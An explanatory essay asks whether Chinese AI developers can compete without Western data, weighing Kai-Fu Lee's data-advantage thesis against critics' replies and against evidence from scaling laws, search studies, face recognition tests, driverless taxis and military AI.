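# Can Chinese AI firms compete without Western data?

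## What was the argument that China's data would give it the lead?

In the late 2010s many analysts believed China would lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) because it had more data than any other country. They pointed to its 1.4 billion people, their habit of doing nearly everything by phone, and rules that left companies fairly free to use the resulting data. The best-known advocate of this view was Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and venture capitalist who had run Google's business in China. Sceptics answered that records of Chinese shoppers and commuters are of little use for serving anyone else. Both sides wrote before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and mostly had in mind AI systems that learn from customers, whereas the systems now at the centre of the rivalry learn first from text.

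### Learning from customers and learning from text

A modern AI system learns from examples, called training data. Software searches the data for correlations between inputs and outcomes, then uses them to make predictions about new cases. Lee liked to illustrate this with consumer loans. A lender feeds in everything its app has recorded about past borrowers and sets the goal of a low default rate, and the system identifies which details help predict default. Lee explained in a lecture, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, that the charge left on a borrower's phone helps slightly. Such systems use deep learning, which passes data through many layers of simple calculations. In the form Lee described, it needs a huge number of examples of one narrow task.

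User data are records of what people do with a product, such as clicks, purchases, trips and conversations. Shopping sites and delivery apps can also use these records as training data, since each click is evidence of what a customer wants. The company with the most customers gets the most data, which its competitors don't see.

The developer of a language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, first trains it to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words and word fragments (tokens). This long first stage, called pretraining, mostly uses web pages, books and public code that people wrote for other purposes. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a reward when it succeeds, and so produces its own practice data. A language model can therefore be very good before it has any users, while a delivery app has nothing to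 learn from until it has customers.

The 2018 argument was mostly about consumer internet firms. These were Baidu (search), Alibaba (shopping and payments) and Tencent (owner of the messaging and payment app WeChat) in China, and Google, Amazon and Facebook (now Meta) in the United States. The leading developers of language models overlap only partly with that group. In the United States they are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. In China they include Alibaba, which makes Qwen, ByteDance, which created TikTok, and two younger companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Several of the Chinese developers release open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the learned parameters and run the model.

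So when someone asks whether a Chinese firm can manage without "Western data", the phrase may mean any of these:

- Public text and code from the mostly English-language web. A Chinese developer can download much of this, as an American one can.
- Records of users in Western markets. A company gets these mainly by having customers there.
- Outputs of Western AI models. A developer can put questions to a rival's model and train its own on the answers, a practice called distillation.

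A firm with no customers in Europe or America lacks user records from those places, but it may still have plenty of Western text. The 2018 debate was almost entirely about user records.

### Lee's case

Lee made the argument in a December 2017 paper with Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and at length in the book *AI Superpowers* (September 2018). Stripped down, it has three premises and a conclusion:

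1. AI has moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation.
2. Implementation rewards large amounts of data, competent engineers and a supportive government more than it rewards brilliant researchers.
3. China has more data, more competent engineers and a more supportive government than the United States.
4. Therefore China will catch up with the United States in AI, and then pass it.

The first premise concerns the history of AI research. Lee counted one real breakthrough in sixty-two years, deep learning, and thought another was possible within ten years but hard to predict. Until the next breakthrough, the work was to apply deep learning to one industry after another. In *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race*, Barrett (2018) quoted Lee's view that the contest was over who could "implement faster and better" and was no longer decided by invention. Lee granted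 that Americans led in research, but he noted in an interview for WBUR's *What Does The Future Of Tech Hold?* (2018) that American scientists publish their papers, so anyone can build on them.

Lee's second premise was that the best way to improve an AI product was to get more data, which would help far more than hiring three brilliant scientists. Axios' *New paper* (2017) reported the same idea from his paper with Triolo, in which a very good scientist with masses of data beats a "super scientist" with little. Lee also expected the strong to get stronger, because more data make a better product, which attracts more users, who supply more data.

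Lee supported the third premise with figures on consumer behaviour. Chinese consumers ordered takeaway meals 10 times as much as Americans, used mobile payments 50 times as much and shared bicycles 300 times as much, according to CBS News' *China's greatest natural resource may be its data*. Lee gave a lower general estimate at the Council on Foreign Relations, supposing that a Chinese app has three to four times as many users as its American equivalent and records three to four times as much about each. Together these imply nine to sixteen times as much data, which Lee rounded to a tenfold advantage.

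The ratios for takeaways, payments and bicycles come from three businesses in which Chinese phone apps were far ahead, and extra data on bicycle trips does not help a system that reads X-rays. The tenfold figure is a rough guess, and its first factor makes sense only if each company draws its users from its home country. Lee also had a stake in the matter, since his firm, Sinovation Ventures, invested almost exclusively in China, AI was its largest field, and its portfolio included shared-bicycle companies.

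Lee compared Chinese and American engineers by level of expertise. Among perhaps a thousand "super experts" in the world, Americans outnumbered Chinese ten to one. China had somewhat more of the hundred thousand ordinary experts, and many more of the million people with basic competence. Lee said that workforce could build AI products but would not "disrupt AI", and if the first premise holds, it doesn't need to.

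Lee said the government supported AI mostly by "setting the tone". The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan in July 2017. As far as Lee knew, the plan came with no central government money, but banks that read it became more willing to buy AI software. Local governments then built a highway in Zhejiang province with sensors that communicate with cars, and new districts that put cars and pedestrians on separate levels. Lee and Triolo also saw an advantage in the absence of obstacles such as lengthy public debates over new technology and unions that try to delay driverless trucks. Lee was more guarded about privacy than some who borrowed the argument. He said Chinese users scrutinised companies less than Americans did but were starting to ask for protection, and that selling personal data was already a crime.

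*China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* (Gao and Wu, 2018) reported Lee's forecast that China would catch up with the United States in five years, by 2023. *How China’s Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (Chandler, 2018) summarised the book as predicting that China would lead within a decade, by about 2028. The 2017 paper made the strongest claim, that other countries would find China's data advantage "insurmountable".

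In BCG's *How AI Will Reshape Companies, Industries, and Nations*, an interview that preceded the book, Lee predicted that American companies would keep the English-speaking countries and Western Europe, where he thought China had little chance. He pointed out that Americans use Facebook, Chinese use WeChat, and nobody pools the two sets of records. He expected China to be strongest in Southeast Asia, the Islamic countries and Africa, where many users are young, have low incomes and grew up with mobile phones. His view on whether Chinese user data win customers in the West was therefore closer to the sceptics' than the slogan about Saudi Arabia suggests.

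### Sheehan's five dimensions

Matt Sheehan, an analyst at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's in-house think tank in Chicago, gave the most careful early reply in *Much Ado About Data* (2019). He objected to treating data as a single thing that one country has more of. He compared it to labour, where an economy benefits from its workforce's skills and freedom to move as well as its size. He then split data into five dimensions and judged the two countries on each. The verdicts below follow the summary in the South China Morning Post's *Think China’s data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*.

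| Dimension | What it measures | Country ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How many users a company can learn from | Tied |
| Depth | How many sides of each user's life the records cover | China |
| Quality | Accuracy, and storage in a consistent, machine-readable form | United States |
| Diversity | The variety of people, languages and behaviour in the records | United States |
| Access | How easily companies and officials can obtain data, above all from public places | China |

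The judgment that the two countries tie on quantity is surprising, and it contradicts Lee's tenfold estimate. WeChat grew very fast because of China's 800 million internet users, but it stalled at 1.1 billion accounts because few people outside the country adopted it. Facebook, from a much smaller home market, had 2.3 billion users. A Chinese company can grow faster within its home market, but an American one can eventually reach more users.

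Sheehan agreed with Lee that China led on depth of data. People in China used their phones for bicycle trips, restaurant meals and doctors' appointments, so Tencent or Alibaba could track a customer's day in a way that Google could not. China also led on access to data because of its street cameras. City governments shared their footage with firms such as Alibaba for traffic management, and police forces supplied face recognition start-ups with hundreds of millions of scans, which the authorities also used to track the Uighur minority. American cities were meanwhile banning face recognition. But Sheehan thought China's lead on access was exaggerated, since many cameras had no AI and many agencies could not store or combine their footage.

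The United States had better-quality data. American hospitals, companies and public offices had spent decades putting their records into databases, while many Chinese ones had not, and a system cannot learn to diagnose patients from thousands of handwritten slips. Chinese figures were also less reliable. Sheehan gave the example of a smog warning system, which would learn false correlations and give false warnings if officials had recorded past pollution wrongly.

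Diversity matters most for foreign markets. Sheehan wrote that a face recognition system trained on a billion Chinese faces will be excellent at recognising Chinese faces but may struggle in Ethiopia or Norway. Speech recognition has the same problem with accents. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on. Google and Facebook were less exposed to it because they had users in most countries.

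Sheehan then added a qualification that people who cite the face example usually leave out. China is economically very mixed, so its companies hold detailed records on the rich of Shanghai, who spend much as rich Singaporeans do, and on poor farmers in Guizhou, whose circumstances resemble those in parts of Indonesia or India. American companies had users in such places but knew far less about what those users bought. Chinese firms might therefore be able to use their systems in other emerging markets, the same ones Lee expected them to win.

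Sheehan called the assessment relatively subjective and asked readers for ways to quantify it, and the Norwegian and Indonesian examples are reasoned guesses, not measurements. The framework did establish that "who has more data?" has no single answer. CSET's *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, a brief from a Georgetown University research centre, likewise found no general advantage for either country and held that one can judge relative strength only sector by sector.

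### A stronger objection, and Lee's concession

Sheehan accepted that data matter but disputed who had the useful kind. Frey (2020), in *China Won’t Win the Race for AI Dominance*, an article for the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, attacked the premise that AI had entered an age of implementation. Data rarely help with problems other than the one they were collected for, so footage of Chinese streets does not help anyone discover drugs. The AI methods of the time also learned inefficiently. DeepMind's AlphaGo had to play millions of games against itself to master the board game Go, far more than any human champion plays. Other systems were so brittle that researchers got one to label dogs and school buses as ostriches by altering pixels in ways no eye could detect. Frey expected the lead to go to whoever found a way to learn more from less data.

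The article warned that abundant data might even hurt China by locking it into the wrong sort of AI, much as oil discoveries helped petrol engines beat electric cars in the early twentieth century. It also argued that China was poorly placed to make the next discovery, because censorship and pressure to conform discourage new ideas. It cited as evidence that none of the 100 most cited patents since 2003 came from China. That is weak evidence about the future, since citations take years to build up and favour countries that started early. The article's warning that data-hungry methods would soon run into diminishing returns, and perhaps another slump in AI funding, has held up less well, since the language models of the following years came from more data and more computing power.

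Lee had already acknowledged that new techniques could erase China's data advantage. At an Asia House conference in Singapore, Lee named training AI with less data as one of the next great breakthroughs, but added that "it would also neutralise China's advantage." At the Council on Foreign Relations, Lee said the premise that there would be no second breakthrough like deep learning "may very well be wrong", and that the United States would probably lead one if it came. Sheehan similarly argued that if reinforcement learning, which generates its own data, proved widely useful, data would become less valuable, while advanced chips and research talent would become more valuable.

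Later developments did not clearly support either side. In a 2020 interview, Project Syndicate's *The Art of AI*, Lee listed understanding natural language and learning from a small number of examples among the breakthroughs still missing. Language models can now do much of both, but only after pretraining on trillions of words. Developers therefore need more data than before, and they need it from a different source, since records of takeaway orders cannot replace text. The argument for a Chinese advantage has shifted accordingly. Chen (2026), in *Why data may become China’s most durable advantage in the AI race*, described a national effort to build up Chinese-language data, a field that looks "more winnable" while the United States restricts China's access to technology.

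### The claims to test

Lee's conclusion and the replies to it depend on several claims that can be true or false independently of one another:

- More data improve an AI system enough to outweigh better research or more computing power.
- Data about people in one country help a product that serves people in another. Lee's forecast for Southeast Asia and Africa gains from this, and the sceptics doubt it for the West.
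- A Chinese developer can train a competitive language model without Western users, by drawing on public text and code and perhaps on the outputs of American models.
- Chinese law and policy leave firms freer to use data than their American rivals are.
- Competent engineers in large numbers are enough, and China has them.
- Chinese systems have drawn level, as Lee forecast for 2023. If they have not, a lack of data is the reason, and not a lack of something else, such as chips.
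- Chinese products attract users abroad, as TikTok did, and those users' data then improve the products.
- Belief in a Chinese data advantage changes what governments do, whether or not the advantage exists. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told the South China Morning Post in 2019 that the "myth" was already strengthening the case against privacy law in the United States.

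## How much does more data improve an AI system?

Lee's argument holds only if extra data is worth more than better research or more computing power. More data nearly always helps, but each new batch helps less than the last. Researchers have measured this decline most precisely for language models. For products that learn from user data, the best evidence comes from economists who study shops and search engines.

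### The scaling law for text

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, derived the best-known one at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They trained more than 400 language models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. This formula fitted the results:

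L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents a and b determine how fast those two terms shrink as N and D grow.

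The published constants were somewhat wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and found that the formula with those constants did not fit them. DeepMind's researchers had rounded the exponents too coarsely, and their fitting software had stopped before reaching the best answer, as one of them later confirmed.

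| Constant | What it describes | Original fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Loss that no model can avoid | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | Scale of the loss from limited size | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| a | How fast that loss shrinks with size | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | Scale of the loss from limited data | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| b | How fast that loss shrinks with data | 0.28 | 0.37 |

China has about four times as many people as the United States. If this gave a Chinese developer four times as much data, an assumption generous to Lee, the data term would fall by about a third with b = 0.28 (4^−0.28 ≈ 0.68), and by 40% with the corrected exponent. The other two terms would not change. Lee's own estimate of a tenfold advantage would roughly halve the data term.

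The effect on the whole loss is smaller. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the original constants give a loss of 1.94, of which the data term accounts for only 0.16. Quadrupling the data would lower the loss to 1.88. With the corrected constants, the loss would fall from 1.97 to 1.94. Most of the remaining loss is E, which nobody can remove, so it is fairer to compare the gain with the part that developers can reduce. Quadrupling the data removes about a fifth of that part on either set of constants. This is a real advantage, but a rival could match it in other ways, such as using a larger model or a better training method.

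Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so using four times as many tokens also takes four times the computation unless the developer shrinks the model. Each compute budget has a best balance between model size and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives it by substituting the budget into the formula and finding the model size with the lowest loss. Because a and b are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes as the budget grows. In the corrected fit, it is about 20 tokens per parameter.

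DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had too little training data for its size, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in the example above, used the same computing budget with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over 7 percentage points higher than Gopher. More data therefore helps a great deal when a developer has too little for the size of its model. A developer that already has enough gains almost nothing from more text of a similar kind without more chips to process it, although having more text does let it be more selective about what it uses.

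The formula has limits even for text. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes DeepMind's own experiments well, but that its forecasts for larger training runs get worse as the gap in computing power grows. The formula's constants also depend on the training text. For Gopher's computing budget, the original fit on one collection of web pages gave a best model size of 40 billion parameters, while *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found 70 billion on another collection.

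For a lender or a delivery app, the formula is a rough guide at most. Its loss measures how well a model predicts text, while these companies care about unpaid loans and repeat orders. The formula was also fitted on the assumption that nearly every token is new to the model, but customers repeat themselves, and the millionth order for noodles adds little to the first thousand. User data also go out of date faster than most text. The curve probably has the same general shape for these products, but someone has to measure its steepness for each one.

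### What user data add to a product

*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) examined how more data affected Amazon's sales forecasts. A retailer's data can grow because it sells more products or because it sells each product for longer. Statistical theory predicts diminishing returns to both, with errors shrinking in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data. In Amazon's records, forecasts for a given product improved as its sales history grew longer, but adding more products made essentially no difference.

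Search engines are a better test of Lee's idea, because they learn from their users' clicks. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025), Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020 Cliqz answered the same 5,000 queries using the same algorithm but twelve different amounts of its past click records, from 0.1% to all of them. Nearly 600 people then rated a sample of the results, alongside results from Google and Bing, without knowing which engine had produced them.

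For popular queries, quality stopped improving at about 20% of Cliqz's data, and Cliqz did about as well as Google. For rare queries, which users typed about once a week, quality was still rising when Cliqz used all its data, and Google was clearly better. Rare queries made up 74% of all searches. Because Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed, the experiment isolates the effect of data unusually well. It doesn't show whether Cliqz would have caught up with Google if it had owned Google's records.

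Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, found a smaller effect at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. As searches accumulated, they tracked 43,991 search terms that Bing had not recorded in the previous year. To exclude other causes, they counted only the changes in clicks that they could trace to a change in the top result. Each doubling of the data added about half a percentage point to the share of searches that end in a click. Going from one search to 5,000 for a given term raised that share by 6.1 points. Four times the data would add roughly one point. Access to all of Google's data would raise Bing's overall click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

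Lee's cycle, in which more data attracts more users and more users produce more data, also requires people to switch to the better product. The Bing study tested this with 2,354 internet users. When the researchers reversed the order of Bing's results for some of them, Bing's share in that group fell by about 3.4 percentage points. That drop was not statistically significant, though the data are consistent with a drop of up to 9 points. In a simulation where Google had to give Bing its click records, Google's market share stayed at 88.9%. Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative because it relies on strong assumptions and on new queries only. But if their results are even roughly right, the cycle works slowly in web search.

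The two studies seem to conflict, since Klein and colleagues think small search engines can't compete without shared data. I expect much of the difference comes from where each company started.

Cliqz had few users and too little data on most queries, while Bing already had a tenth of the American desktop market. Alibaba, Tencent, Google and Meta are far more like Bing than Cliqz, so multiplying their data would probably bring them modest gains, mostly in unusual cases.

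A company that lacks data can sometimes use a competitor's. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, ran an experiment with a smaller Chinese search engine that drew some of its search suggestions from the market leader. When the engine lost access to the leader's suggestions, clicks on its own suggestions fell by 4.6%. The leader's data clearly had value, but the smaller engine kept most of its performance without them.

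Some evidence for Lee's side comes from research on the depth of records, where Sheehan also thought China was ahead. In *Complementarities in learning from data*, Schäfer and Sapi (2023) used records from Yahoo's search engine and found that knowing more about each user helps the system learn faster from users in general. Studies that count only the number of searches may therefore underestimate the advantage of a company like Tencent. But depth also has diminishing returns. *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* compared personalised recommendations with a human editor's choices in a field experiment on a news site. The algorithm drew more attention from readers once it had enough data about them, but the returns to further data soon dwindled, and the editor did better on breaking news.

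### Why capability depends less on user numbers than it did

Pretraining requires text but no customers, and a developer that runs short of good text can use it more than once. DeepMind did this on a small scale when it trained Chinchilla, going through Wikipedia 3.4 times but using only about a fifth of the available news articles. A model also needs fewer tokens per parameter when the text is better, according to a 2024 finding by Bi and colleagues at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which Besiroglu and colleagues cite.

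Another substitute is synthetic data, meaning training examples that a model writes. For instance, a model can turn a textbook page into exercises with worked solutions. Distillation is one source of such data. Synthetic text can present known facts in more useful forms, but it can also pass on the model's mistakes, and it contains no new evidence of what customers want.

Reinforcement learning has probably done the most to make an AI system's capability less dependent on its developer having many users. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known solutions or coding tasks with automatic tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, the program marks them, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps in successful attempts. The main cost is computing power, so chips become more valuable relative to data,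 as Sheehan had anticipated.

The first models trained to reason at length before answering appeared in September 2024. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, its Capabilities Index. After that date, the best score on the index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, which roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

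The timing alone doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, because developers were also spending more on chips and gaining users. Two models from the same company provide stronger evidence. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, scored 133 on Epoch AI's index. R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released less than four weeks later, scored 140. No company could have gathered enough new user data in that time to explain the gain.

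### Conversations and agent sessions as a scarce input

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, but much paid work can't be checked this way. No automatic test can establish whether a market analysis is useful or whether a redesigned program does what the client meant. The people who asked for the work can judge it, and they leave evidence when they accept an answer, correct it or give up. This evidence is especially rich when the model works as an agent, using software tools to carry out a long task, because the record covers every step as well as the result.

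*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that access to data from real-world use has become key to further progress. It points to coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whose developers could train directly on user feedback. The essay calls this the first clear technical area in which closed models can dominate open-weight ones. A company that releases a model for anyone to download does not see what most people do with it.

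The search studies give this argument some support. User data kept their value longest for rare queries, and the essay predicts that closed models will do best in markets where "an individual user constantly presents new challenges". Almost every long agent task is rare in that sense. But the argument is a forecast, and nobody has published a measurement of how much a million agent sessions improve a model. Interconnects also concedes that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead of open ones by mid-2026, despite their greater computing power. If the forecast is right, the valuable records will come from professionals who give agents difficult work, and a country's population is a poor guide to how many of those professionals a company can attract.

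## Does data gathered in China help a product used elsewhere?

More data gathered in China may improve a system there without improving it elsewhere. In 2019, Sheehan warned that a system trained on Chinese faces might struggle in Norway. That was a reasoned guess, which can now be tested in face recognition, driverless taxis and military AI. In this section, "Western data" means records of people, streets and conditions in Western markets, not web text or the outputs of American models.

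### Why a model gets worse when it moves

To see how distribution shift, the mismatch between training data and real use, causes errors, suppose a lender trains a model on borrowers in Shanghai and then opens in Jakarta, where applicants are younger, carry cheaper phones and earn less regular incomes. The model will probably make more mistakes there. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how many more. Their theorem applies to systems that answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a borrower will default. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, it is:

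error abroad ≤ error at home + ½d + λ

- **Error at home** is the share of domestic cases that the model gets wrong. If the lender misjudges 5 of every 100 borrowers in Shanghai, it is 5%.
- **d** measures how far the two markets differ. Take any two models the lender could have trained, and count how often they disagree about applicants in Shanghai and in Jakarta. A model that looks at income and a model that looks at the age of the phone might disagree on 10% of applicants in Shanghai and 25% in Jakarta. If no other pair of models shows a wider gap, ½d is 15 percentage points.
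- **λ** (lambda) is the error of the best single model for both places. Find the model with the lowest total error across the two cities, and add its error in Shanghai to its error in Jakarta. With 2% in one and 3% in the other, λ is 5%.

With these invented numbers, the lender's model will misjudge at most 25% of borrowers in Jakarta, and possibly far fewer.

λ grows when the same fact means different things in different places. Lee's example of a lender used the charge left on a borrower's phone. If a low battery goes with carelessness in Shanghai but with power cuts in Jakarta, no single rule about batteries suits both cities.

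The proof compares the lender's model with the best shared model. Whenever the lender's model is wrong about someone in Jakarta, either the shared model is also wrong or the two predictions differ. So the lender's error rate in Jakarta is at most the shared model's error rate there plus the rate at which the predictions differ. By the definition of d, that second rate is at most ½d higher in Jakarta than in Shanghai. In Shanghai, the predictions can differ only when at least one model is wrong, so they differ at a rate no higher than the sum of the two models' error rates there. Adding these bounds gives the formula.

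Data on more Chinese borrowers reduces only a lender's error in China. A lender with a billion Chinese customers faces the same d and λ in Jakarta as one with ten million, if both take the same kind of model there, which is the sceptics' case in precise terms. The theorem is also consistent with Sheehan's qualification. The suggestion that records of poor farmers in Guizhou might help in Indonesia amounts to a claim that d is small for some pairs of markets.

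A company can estimate the difference between markets before lending abroad by training a classifier to tell Shanghai applications from Jakarta ones. The more often the classifier fails, the more alike the markets are. Estimating λ is harder because the company has to know which Jakarta borrowers repaid. For large neural networks, which can fit almost any pattern, d tends to be so big that the ceiling is useless, but the formula is still a good list of what can go wrong.

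Ben-David and colleagues also asked what happens when a company has a few local examples to add to its large domestic collection. It can then train a model to minimise a weighted average:

α × (error on local examples) + (1 − α) × (error on home examples)

The weight α ranges from 0, which uses only data from home, to 1, which uses only local data. The best value depends on how different the markets are and how many examples the company has from each. In a test on sentiment classification, where a model judges whether a text is positive or negative, an intermediate weight beat both extremes and also beat counting every example equally. Data from home can therefore be a useful start if the company also gets some local data to correct it.

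### Face recognition in American tests

A face recognition system uses a neural network to turn each photo into a list of numbers. It scores how similar two lists are and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. Operators normally set one threshold for everybody. If the network was trained on few faces from some region, it may give different people from that region similar lists, and too many of their scores will then reach the threshold. *FRTE Demographics*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, names such under-representation as a possible cause of high false positive rates.

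In a fairly old paper, *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips, Jiang and colleagues merged eight algorithms from Western countries into one and five from East Asian countries into another. At the strict settings that security work requires, the Western algorithm recognised Caucasian faces better than East Asian ones, and the East Asian algorithm did the reverse.

NIST then ran a much larger test, reported in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). It covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and used 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people from American visa, immigration, border and police records. False positive rates, which measure how often an algorithm matches photos of two different people, often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than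 3. On the good-quality immigration photos, most algorithms had the highest false positive rates for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and the lowest for people from Eastern Europe.

Several algorithms from China were exceptions to this pattern, with low false positive rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on Caucasian ones. NIST added in its announcement that American algorithms had high false positive rates on Asian faces, while some algorithms from Asian countries showed no such dramatic gap between Asian and Caucasian faces.

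These results support Sheehan only in part. They suggest that Chinese developers had avoided a weakness common among their competitors, but they do not show that Chinese systems fail on Norwegians. Grother and colleagues tested the algorithms as the companies submitted them and did not investigate causes. They used a developer's location as a proxy for the faces in its training data, which is reasonable but crude, since a company in Beijing can also train on foreign photos.

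NIST's overall rankings count against the strong form of the sceptics' argument. In August 2020, seven of the top ten algorithms on the overall leaderboard were Chinese, according to Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics*. ID Tech Wire's *Megvii, Middle Eastern Firms Crowd Top Rankings in NIST's Latest FRTE Report* (2024) reported that Megvii, a Beijing company, was tied for first place in one-to-one matching in March 2024. A system that could handle only Chinese faces would not have ranked so high on photos from American visa offices and police stations. Western companies are competitive too. The French firm IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had achieved top results in NIST's latest test of searches through large databases.

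But a system can rank first in NIST's tests and still mistake two strangers for the same person far more often when they come from one part of the world than from another. Developers enter the tests mainly to show that their systems produce few false negatives, and a person's region of origin mostly affects false positives.

This still happens. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives an example from searches for people who were not in the database. One algorithm returned a false match for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for East European women. Part of the difference arose because the database held 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 East European women, which gave the algorithm more chances to pick a wrong East Asian face. Correcting for the numbers of women leaves a ratio of about 60. With another algorithm in the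 same test, the ratio was no more than 3.

In *Face Recognition*, a June talk, Grother (2026) showed false match rates for an algorithm from the Slovak firm Innovatrics. At a single worldwide threshold, the algorithm falsely matched men aged 20 to 35 in about 1 in 24,000 pairs from Poland, about 1 in 3,900 from China and about 1 in 1,550 from Ghana.

NIST blames these gaps on training data that lack variety and on developers who do not train their systems to equalise false positives across groups. Developers can fix both. Idemia's search algorithm had no detectable gap in false positives in the 2019 test, and NIST has since found that other developers have reduced theirs. In face recognition, a company based in any country can overcome distribution shift if it makes the effort.

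### Who buys Chinese face recognition

Chinese companies sell these systems abroad. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Steven Feldstein counted 63 countries with AI surveillance technology from Chinese firms and 32 with technology from American firms. The count covers smart-city platforms and policing software as well as face recognition.

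*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that China was more likely than other countries to export face recognition technology, and that its lead there was larger than in other frontier technologies. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, above all in years of domestic unrest. American exports of the same technology did not follow this pattern.

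Foreign sales of Chinese facial recognition are weak evidence that Chinese training data work well for foreign faces. A government that fears protests may care more about price, credit and a seller who asks few questions than about how accurately the system identifies its citizens. The sales fit Lee's forecast that Chinese AI would do best outside the West, though the reasons seem to be largely political.

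In 2018 CloudWalk, a face recognition firm from Guangzhou, agreed to supply Zimbabwe with a national face recognition system. Amy Hawkins reported in *Foreign Policy* that the deal would give the company data on Zimbabwean faces, which it wanted because its systems did worse on darker skin. CloudWalk already had plenty of data on Chinese faces, and more of it would not have corrected this distribution shift.

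### Driverless taxis

Some of the knowledge needed for driving applies everywhere, and some is local. A car brakes the same way in Wuhan and Dubai, and a laser scanner measures distance equally well in both, but signs, lane markings, right-of-way rules and other drivers' habits vary. Operators therefore usually survey a new district, map its lanes and signals in detail, and drive it with a person at the wheel before carrying passengers without a driver.

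The Chinese companies Baidu (through its Apollo Go service), WeRide and Pony.ai have taken their self-driving taxis abroad. WeRide began carrying passengers in Abu Dhabi in late 2021 with a safety operator in the car. It started a service there with Uber in December 2024 and began driverless commercial rides in November 2025. Baidu didn't announce its Abu Dhabi partnership until March 2025, but its local partner, AutoGo, also received a permit for driverless commercial service that November.

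WeRide thus took about four years and Baidu about eight months. Baidu was faster partly because the technology had matured by 2025 and the regulator was ready to issue permits. Still, eight months was evidently enough for a company with a large service at home to adapt to some districts of a very different city. Its rides in China probably helped it handle rare events that look much the same anywhere, such as a child running into the road.

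Hong Kong is a harder test in one respect, because traffic there drives on the left, unlike on the mainland. Apollo Go received a licence for a trial there in November 2024. The trial began near the airport with an operator on board, and the authorities later let Apollo Go extend it to other districts.

Progress in the West was slower. At the end of 2025, Pony.ai had permission to test in Luxembourg, and Baidu had agreed with Uber and Lyft to start trials in London in 2026. American rules on Chinese cars kept all three Chinese companies out of the United States.

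These dates are an imperfect guide to the value of data. Outsiders can't tell from a permit how much local driving or mapping a city required. Permits also depend on politics, and the Gulf cities have wide new roads, little rain and governments that want the service. London lacks the roads and the dry weather, though its government may also want the service. The experience abroad so far fits the idea that a developer needs some local data in every city but doesn't have to start from nothing.

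### Military AI

If Chinese consumer data helped the Chinese military, Lee's argument would matter well beyond business. Ryseff (2020), in *The United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies*, found that Chinese AI experts also believed in a durable data advantage, and many American analysts worried that they were right.

CSET's *Messier than Oil*, also from 2020, mostly rejected that worry. Military tasks depend on the environment in which a system operates, so commercial data and models rarely transfer to them. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of this line of argument, gives the example of a self-driving tank crossing shell craters, which would gain nothing from civilian traffic data. The Chinese government can requisition commercial data in a way that the American government can't, but that power is of little use if the data don't fit the military task.

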